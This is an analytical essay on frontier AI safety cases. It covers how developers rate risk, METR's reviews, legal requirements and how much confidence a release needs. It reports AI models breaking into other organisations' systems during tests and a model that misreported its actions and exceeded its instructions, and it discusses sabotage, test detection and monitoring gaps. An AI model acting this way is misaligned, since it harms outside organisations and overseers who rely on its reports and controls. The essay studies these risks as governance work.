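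Ziosi and colleagues are less sure that safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers designed safety cases for mature technology, and the cases become less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A polished case could create a false sense of safety. These problems are a good reason to state what a case leaves out, but they also affect any other way of justifying a release. A developer without a safety case would face the same unknown hazards, and less of its reasoning would be open to inspection.

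The hardest method to carry over may be the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues notice that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite, and suggest this principle eases the problem. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, and the developer could never stop reducing the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations with infinite harms for much the same reason and compare them to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. To use the principle, a developer would have to put a finite value on the worst outcome or set a separate limit on its probability.

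## What confidence do developers state for their own models?

Anthropic grades the risks from its models in words such as "very low". OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask whether safeguards have reduced a risk far enough, so their assessments end in yes or no. None of the three appears to require a stated level of confidence, such as 95%, before releasing a model.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic first tried its current risk report format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was practice for possible requirements under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for severe risks. The third version of that policy made such reports regular, and Anthropic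 expects to publish one every three to six months.

The first was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. It covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and rates four threats.

| Threat | What could happen | Rating in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | A model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it, which makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
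| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or helps AI systems with dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups gain access to them | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create something far worse than past catastrophes | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

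Only the last rating separates the two kinds of probability a safety case can involve. "Low" describes the risk, and "substantial uncertainty" describes Anthropic's confidence in its own assessment. In the other three ratings, a reader can't tell whether "very low" already accounts for the chance that the argument is wrong.

Anthropic based the sabotage rating partly on its belief that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had no dangerous coherent goals (a trustworthiness argument) and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the tests (an inability argument). It also relied on monitoring and security controls. Anthropic said the rating would have to rise if AI models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, as senior employees do. It would then consider serious sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on how closely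 people monitored them.

The policy also expresses its standard of argument in words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the policy's design principle is flexibility and a "strong argument", and that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company. "Strong" leaves as much to judgement as "unacceptable" does in the cyber-misuse template.

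### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the period up to July 15. It raises the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, formerly called the sabotage threat, from "very low" to "low". It now also rates the risk from automated research as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products, which brings the company closer to the conditions it had warned about in February.

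Anthropic gave a different reason for the first change. Its *System Card* (2026) for two September models attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the company disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Uncertainty alone can justify a higher risk rating, because more doubt about an argument for very low risk raises the estimated total risk, even if the risk implied by the argument is unchanged.

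In the August report Anthropic also grades the steps of its argument. One of its main claims is that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and not just in particular contexts, is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
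- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

None of the four subclaims is as strong as the claim they support, so the conclusion depends on how much each adds to the others. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the subclaims rest on independent evidence, multiplying the doubts gives 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.2, or about 0.5%. If they all rest on the same evidence, the doubt stays at 20%. The real figure is probably in between, because a model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test could distort both the alignment assessment and the comparison with earlier models.

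Anthropic also acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which could catch mistakes in the reasoning but is weak evidence about whether Claude hides anything.

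### Turning a rating into a probability

Take the February rating for sabotage, "very low but not negligible". To turn it into a probability, a reader would first need to know what event it describes. Anthropic's threat is sabotage that greatly raises the chance of a later catastrophe, and the company gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. The harm therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe was already:

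added risk = chance of such sabotage × 0.5 × chance of catastrophe without it

Next, the reader needs a numerical range for "very low but not negligible", which one person might take to mean 0.1% and another 2%. The table shows the added risk for these two readings and two views of the underlying danger.

| Meaning of "very low but not negligible" | If the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 1% | If it is otherwise 10% |
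| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest. The spread between the columns is plausible, since AI experts and professional forecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of about eight on the chance of human extinction from AI.

The reader would also need to know what time period the claim covers. Sabotage is less likely in the months between two reports than over the whole time a model is in use, and a catastrophe it contributes to might come years later.

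Anthropic assesses both marginal risk, which its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. If an organisation without Claude would use a rival's model that is just as likely to sabotage it, Claude's marginal risk is zero, but the organisation is in the same danger with either model. If five developers each assessed only marginal risk, all five could correctly call their own contribution negligible while the total risk stayed high. Publishing both assessments avoids this problem, as long as readers know which one the headline rating describes.

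### OpenAI's move to safety cases

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the standard that the company began to rewrite in August 2026. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing such harm, and it needs these safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the same test and does not attach a number to "sufficiently". A group of internal safety leaders reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

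Two events in the summer of 2026 challenged this standard. One was the July incident at Hugging Face. The other was preliminary evidence, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates to 2023 and that OpenAI denied the new measures were simply a reaction to the incident.

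In September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training but doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. In November, it described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and then to public release. It wrote that the new requirements "give us greater confidence", which is a comparison with its own earlier practice and does not specify how confident the company is. OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case.

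OpenAI does publish some figures about how it operates. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing during monitoring. It expects staff to pause the activity if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An outsider with access to the logs could check how often that happens. The seven-day branch of the cyber-misuse argument needs figures of this kind for withdrawing a released product, but these cover training, tests and some other internal use of tools.

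### Google DeepMind's "acceptable level"

Google DeepMind requires a safety case in addition to its ordinary risk assessment when a model reaches a critical capability level, the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model. For risks from automated AI research, the same rule covers high-risk uses inside the company, but not further development of the model.

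DeepMind's framework has no numerical limit for "acceptable" risk. Assessors can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will deploy the model and how often similar harm has happened. For misuse, they can also consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic calls this added risk "marginal risk". DeepMind's framework has no matching estimate for the whole industry.

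DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes several changes in the April version but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The scheming inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro still seems to be the latest full safety case DeepMind has published.

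### What METR's reviewers thought

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments five times.

| Review | Access | METR's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus other material | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and non-public evidence | Agreed, but found several subclaims weak |
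| May 2026, automated research, February report | Additional non-public material | The report did not adequately support "very low" |
| October 2026, misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Affirmed that the risk was low, but questioned the method |
| November 2026, automated research, August report | A private version and extensive non-public data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

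METR's first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the second, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, a reason that had little to do with Anthropic's argument. Anthropic revised its report during the second review, so METR reviewed both versions and recommends reading its review of the original.

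In its May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objects to Anthropic's argument but not necessarily to its conclusion, since the risk could be very low for reasons Anthropic did not give.

The October review was much lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up METR's position: it questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. A veto could keep an unfavourable review from being published, though it need not make a favourable one less reliable. The terms were better in November, when METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything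 and whether its findings depended on the redacted parts.

METR also expressed its confidence in words. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was "low" and calls it "plausible" that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. "Plausible" could mean 20% or 60%, so readers can't tell whether METR thinks Anthropic was probably right about the threshold.

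Few other developers have had this much published scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because one reviewer assessed all four companies, readers have some reason to think that its words mean the same thing each time.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed about earlier assurances

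In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts.

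When Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from that model in February, and when METR agreed in March, neither knew that an early version had already broken into a real system. METR's statement about weeks of public use was still true, because the incident happened in a test. But METR had given real weight to the lack of known incidents, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly people had looked for them.

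Anthropic then ran a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four is a small number to judge a search by. A search that catches only half of all such incidents still has a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. All four also happened in tests built by the same partner with the same setup mistake, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search can find other kinds of incidents.

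The incidents don't show that the February rating was wrong, because it was about catastrophe and no catastrophe followed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which makes the incidents weaker evidence of harmful goals. The incidents cast more doubt on the argument for the rating than on the rating itself, because the argument relied on Anthropic knowing how its models behaved.

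In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low, partly because its biological safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The added risk could be small, since contractors may have been unlikely to misuse the models. But according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively downgraded its assessment for that category. An assessor who had asked in February how Anthropic knew that the filters covered all traffic might have exposed the gap.

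The Hugging Face incident showed a limit in what OpenAI had promised. The company's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and the incident happened in July, before OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. Even a well-supported assurance about deployment would not have covered a model still inside the company's research systems. OpenAI now writes that it should not have relied on sandboxing alone.

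The aftermath also gave some of the missing evidence on whether a developer would stop when it had reason to. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, relates from a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its instructions. These decisions should somewhat raise our confidence that a developer would stop. But a developer loses less by withholding an unreleased model than by withdrawing one that customers pay for, and OpenAI's Sam Altman described the cancellation as normal business, since users would not have liked the model.

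### Why words, and what the critics want

Developers state their confidence in words mainly because they don't think their evidence supports numbers. DeepMind cites the immature science, OpenAI cites the unpredictable complexity of new models, and Anthropic calls the threat from novel weapons "inherently uncertain". METR also uses words instead of numbers, which suggests that outsiders with good access face the same difficulty. A made-up figure such as 0.3% would be no better than "very low", and readers might trust it more.

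The critics mostly accept the ratings and object to how the companies reach them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi calls Anthropic's assessments "a function of vibes" but thinks they usually lead to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low. The complaint is that results rise with each model and Anthropic then judges them not high enough, without making clear what result would have been high enough. Others doubt the people behind the process more than the method. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in October 2026, as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

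Giving numbers has already helped in one of these disputes. In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to thezvi, METR later estimated a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3, for a newer internal model. The two statements are compatible, and the figures show, as the word "low" would not, that the company is close to a doubling and may have passed it.

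Developers could start by stating their confidence in claims that will soon prove true or false. Before its second search, Anthropic could have stated how confident it was that the first search had found every incident. If a company published twenty such figures a year, outsiders could check them against the outcomes and would have some basis for judging how far to trust its estimates of "very low".

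## How much confidence is enough to deploy?

No law or standard specifies how confident a frontier AI developer must be in a safety case before releasing a model. Engineers in older industries rarely state a confidence level either, but their standards set out how much work a dangerous function needs.

### How other industries match effort to danger

Under IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety systems, engineers identify the dangers that need reducing, design a safety function for each, and set a safety integrity level as the target for that function. Level 4 is the strictest. Railways use similar levels, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the failure rates for three of them. The last column shows these rates as the average time between failures.

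| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour, for each function | Average time between failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 110 to 1,100 years |

ISO 26262, for car electronics, assigns levels from A to D based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. DO-178C, for aircraft software, has levels from E up to A. Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, requires testing every condition, which is stricter than the testing of every branch required at Level B.

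Regulators accept Level A software based on long experience with such software rather than a calculated confidence figure, as in other indirect assessments.

Frontier AI has no such experience to draw on. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the approach also doesn't carry over for a more basic reason, which is that a model's design determines only how it learns. A team can therefore follow every recommended step and still not know how the model will behave.

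The performance gap is also very large. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. If a detector made one decision an hour, got 1% of them wrong, and every error were dangerous, its failure rate would be a million times the highest rate that Level 4 allows.

Car makers can partly work around this. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes leaving the AI component unproven and adding a monitor, which engineers can verify, to detect failures and put the car into a safe state. This requires someone to define unacceptable behaviour beforehand, which is much harder for a general-purpose model.

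Feakins and colleagues would like to see research on equivalent standards for frontier AI safety cases, although engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which are closer to a scale of confidence. They describe how confident an auditor is in conclusions about a company's safety and security practices. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor, so readers need both the level and the finding. The levels also apply to a company's practices, whereas a safety case makes a claim about a particular system.

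### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice offers them one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, companies that sign agree to estimate the probability and severity of each risk. They may give these estimates in words, such as "moderate".

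Companies also define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. Estimates of the risk itself are optional. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin has to cover the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that testers failed to draw out its abilities, and that people will get around the safeguards. Companies must also consider how accurate similar past assessments were.

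This margin is the closest the code comes to a required level of confidence, but its size only has to be "appropriate". A developer could base the margin on its own record. If one in ten of its earlier assessments had placed a model a tier too low, the developer could treat every new model as one tier more dangerous than the tests suggest.

Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, details the margin and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions are much like the defeaters in a safety case.

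California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover frontier models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that both require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition specifies the size of the harm but sets no maximum acceptable probability.

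Anterola and colleagues add that California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a limit common to all developers. A company that wrote "95% confidence" into its framework would therefore take on a duty that its rivals could avoid by staying vague.

### From tolerable risk to required confidence

A limit on total risk implies a minimum level of confidence. Let T be the total risk that the decision-maker will tolerate, r the risk if the safety argument is right and h the risk if it is wrong. Rearranging the total-probability formula gives

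required confidence = (h − T) / (h − r)

as long as T lies between r and h.

The top-level claim about the AI coding agent at the fictional RobotCorp has a target of 1 in 10,000 over three months. The team that wrote the case lists the lack of a derivation for this number as an open defeater. Suppose the target is the total risk of unacceptable harm that RobotCorp will tolerate. If the argument supported a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, RobotCorp would have to be certain that the argument was right, because any doubt would push the total risk over the limit. The table shows the case where the engineers can argue for a risk of 1 in 100,000 instead.

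| Risk if the argument is wrong | Confidence needed to tolerate 1 in 10,000 | Confidence needed to tolerate 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 90.9% | Any |
| 1% | 99.1% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 99.91% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 99.991% | 99.9% |

95% confidence would be enough for the 1 in 10,000 target only if the risk stayed below about 0.18% when the argument was wrong. No level of confidence in this argument would be enough for a target of 1 in a million, because the claimed risk is already ten times that.

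The answer also depends on who decides how much risk is tolerable. RobotCorp's robots share a workspace with employees of other companies, who gain little from cheaper programming. If those employees would tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000 and RobotCorp's executives would tolerate 1 in 1,000, the executives could accept 11 times as much doubt about the same argument.

Developers and their customers can disagree in the same way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* tries to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming for RobotCorp. That case is about "severe" harm, which its outside reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit is $10 million. The case also assumes oversight inside Google that a customer doesn't get with the model.

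Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the risk tolerance. They also want it set in advance, because a company that has already estimated a risk has a strong incentive to call it acceptable. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

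Counting benefits can change the required confidence even more. If the coding agent saved RobotCorp $100,000 over the three months and an accident would cost $10 million, the agent would be worth using at any total risk below 1%. With a 10% risk if the argument is wrong, the required confidence drops from 99.91% to 90%. But the company would keep the savings while other people might be injured. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under high uncertainty and for harms that are hard to quantify. Koessler and colleagues cite American rules for oil and gas facilities that set lower risk limits for places such as schools and hospitals.

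### Proposals for numerical limits

Safety-critical industries usually judge a risk by how likely and how severe the harm is. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as the ability to automate an attack, and require more safeguards once a model reaches one. A capability threshold is easier to test but gives little information about the likelihood of harm, which also depends on attackers and defences.

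Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set limits on risk and use them to set capability thresholds. A company would estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let it compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons and divide its effort consistently.

They worry most that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so they want the limits to inform decisions rather than dictate them. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. To make this harder, they suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that nobody can control the overall estimate.

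Any limit also needs a clear scope. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gases and the blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits. A general-purpose model poses far more than three dangers, and a company that split them finely enough could keep each one under its limit while the total risk grew.

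In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' different thresholds into common minimum standards. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide and calculated how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion a year.

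The inputs are mostly the researchers' illustrative estimates. Even the $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which puts the permitted access anywhere from about 7.5% down to 0.75%. The $1 billion comes from the state laws, where it applies to a single incident, but the researchers compare it with a yearly total. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

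They propose extra safeguards once a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network often enough that the lower confidence limit on its success rate is above zero. This trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They chose it so that one lucky run would not trigger the safeguards, but one success is enough, because it always puts the limit they use above zero (at about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts). The trigger also lags behind the most capable models, since two models released in April 2026 had already completed the attack several times between them.

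Some developers look at marginal risk instead. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the baseline might be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can grow without anyone noticing. For example, if each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

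A limit on risk doesn't specify how sure the developer must be that the risk is below it. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support statements such as 90% confidence that a model with a certain test score would cause over $1 billion in expected annual damage. A regulator could write a limit in the same form, such as 95% confidence that expected annual damage is below $1 billion. The regulator would also have to consider how large the damage could be in the other 5% of cases.

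### Which doubt to investigate first

Confidence figures can guide safety work long before anyone agrees on a limit. Barrett and colleagues propose an order for investigating defeaters. Those that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case, because such changes can make other work useless. Each remaining defeater gets a score:

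score = (probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort to resolve it

All three inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a team can give them different weights.

They apply this to the two defeaters in the seven-day branch of the cyber-misuse argument, using hypothetical figures and starting from 17% confidence in the seven-day claim.

| | Monitoring may miss attacks | Staff may not follow the shutdown protocol |
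| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the doubt is justified | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in the seven-day claim if the doubt is refuted | 25% | 20% |
| Gain in confidence | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The developer should therefore investigate monitoring first. If the doubt turns out to be justified, the developer could reduce the model's ability to carry out novel attacks.

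Starting with the doubts most likely to be justified makes sense if the aim is to find a fatal flaw quickly, especially when the system is already in use. But the formula gives the gain in confidence very little influence. The doubt about monitoring would still score 1.25 and come first even if refuting it added nothing to confidence. Barrett and colleagues recognise that the probabilities are about ten times larger than the gains, and they recommend checking how the weights affect the order.

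The effort estimate matters more here. If an unannounced drill could resolve the shutdown question with an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the question's score would double to 1.7 and it would move to the top of the ranking. The method also treats defeaters as independent, although one test might help resolve two of them. Under Assurance 2.0 the developer has to deal with every defeater eventually, so a poor ranking wastes time but shouldn't by itself lead to an unsafe deployment.

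### What to show the decision-maker

The executive or official who approves a release may have little technical training. Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram with at least four ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. High agreement would mean that outsiders with different incentives, such as regulators, had reviewed the case thoroughly. A decision-maker could see from the diagram that an argument was well made but confidence in it was still low.

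The numerical confidence in their own example is low, and they expect it to be similarly low in a realistic cyber-misuse case. The diagram should name the rule used to combine confidences, because the choice of rule can greatly change the result.

The wording of a probability also affects decisions. Patients are more willing to take a drug described as having "a 90% chance of no side-effects" than one described as having a 10% chance of side effects. Barrett and colleagues prefer the negative wording because the positive one may encourage risk-taking. In a safety case, that would mean stating a one in twenty chance that the claim is false instead of 95% confidence that it is true. Giving both seems fairer, because the negative wording can sway people too.

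Decision-makers also need to know what "unacceptable risk" means in the claim. Barrett and colleagues would ideally show a curve of possible losses and their probabilities, but they can't produce one from their analysis of the cyber-misuse case.

They suggest adding a sentencing statement, in which the evaluator judges the case, gives reasons for the judgement, describes the doubts explored and identifies evidence that could prove the judgement wrong. They also recommend testing the diagrams in randomised trials with the intended readers, and keeping the designers out of the feedback rounds.

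### Checking that the decision-maker understands the case

People can approve a clear summary without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and others, August 2026) addresses this problem. It raises the concern that developers are working faster and using AI to write documents that look coherent even if nobody really understands them.

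They propose two documents. Experts write one, an Understanding Basis, which extends the safety case and explains why the available knowledge is enough for the decision. Among other things, it identifies simplifications that are false but "true enough" to be useful, and compares the case with knowledge from other fields.

The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. The decision-maker must be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. Proposed tests include defending the case without help from AI and responding to an AI-written argument that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw.

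No executive can master every detail, so the statement may rely on experts if the decision-maker explains why those experts deserve trust. The decision-maker also states what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not need to know how a particular test works, for instance, but should not approve a release that depends on an assumption they can't assess, unless they have good reason to rely on someone who can.

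The first trial was the RobotCorp case. Four people with different backgrounds worked on it for 12 weeks, playing the roles of experts and decision-maker. They first considered whether to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company and found defeaters they couldn't overcome. They narrowed the plan to a coding agent with additional controls, then changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should invest in developing those controls. They also learned from a British report on insider threats about dangers they had missed, such as an AI agent helping a malicious employee.

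The second trial was the stress test of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The team had no deployment to decide on and only sketched how the method might apply, but they concluded that the approach still worked.

The team designed tests of understanding for RobotCorp, but nobody took them. They had no evidence yet on whether the new controls worked and did not compare the cost of developing them with the expected benefits. They noticed gaps in their own understanding while writing the statements, even though they had built the case themselves. That is encouraging, but Bloomfield both developed the original method and took part in the trial, so an independent test would be more convincing.

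The team also left open how far decision-makers can rely on others in a large company. A chief executive may depend on a technology chief, who depends on a head of research, who depends on the safety engineers. If a serious doubt has a 90% chance of getting through each of these three handovers, it has only a 73% chance of reaching the chief executive.

A further trial could measure whether Personal Understanding Statements improve decisions. Researchers could give executives a safety case with a serious hidden flaw, have half of them complete a statement and the other half read only a summary, and count how many in each group approve the release.
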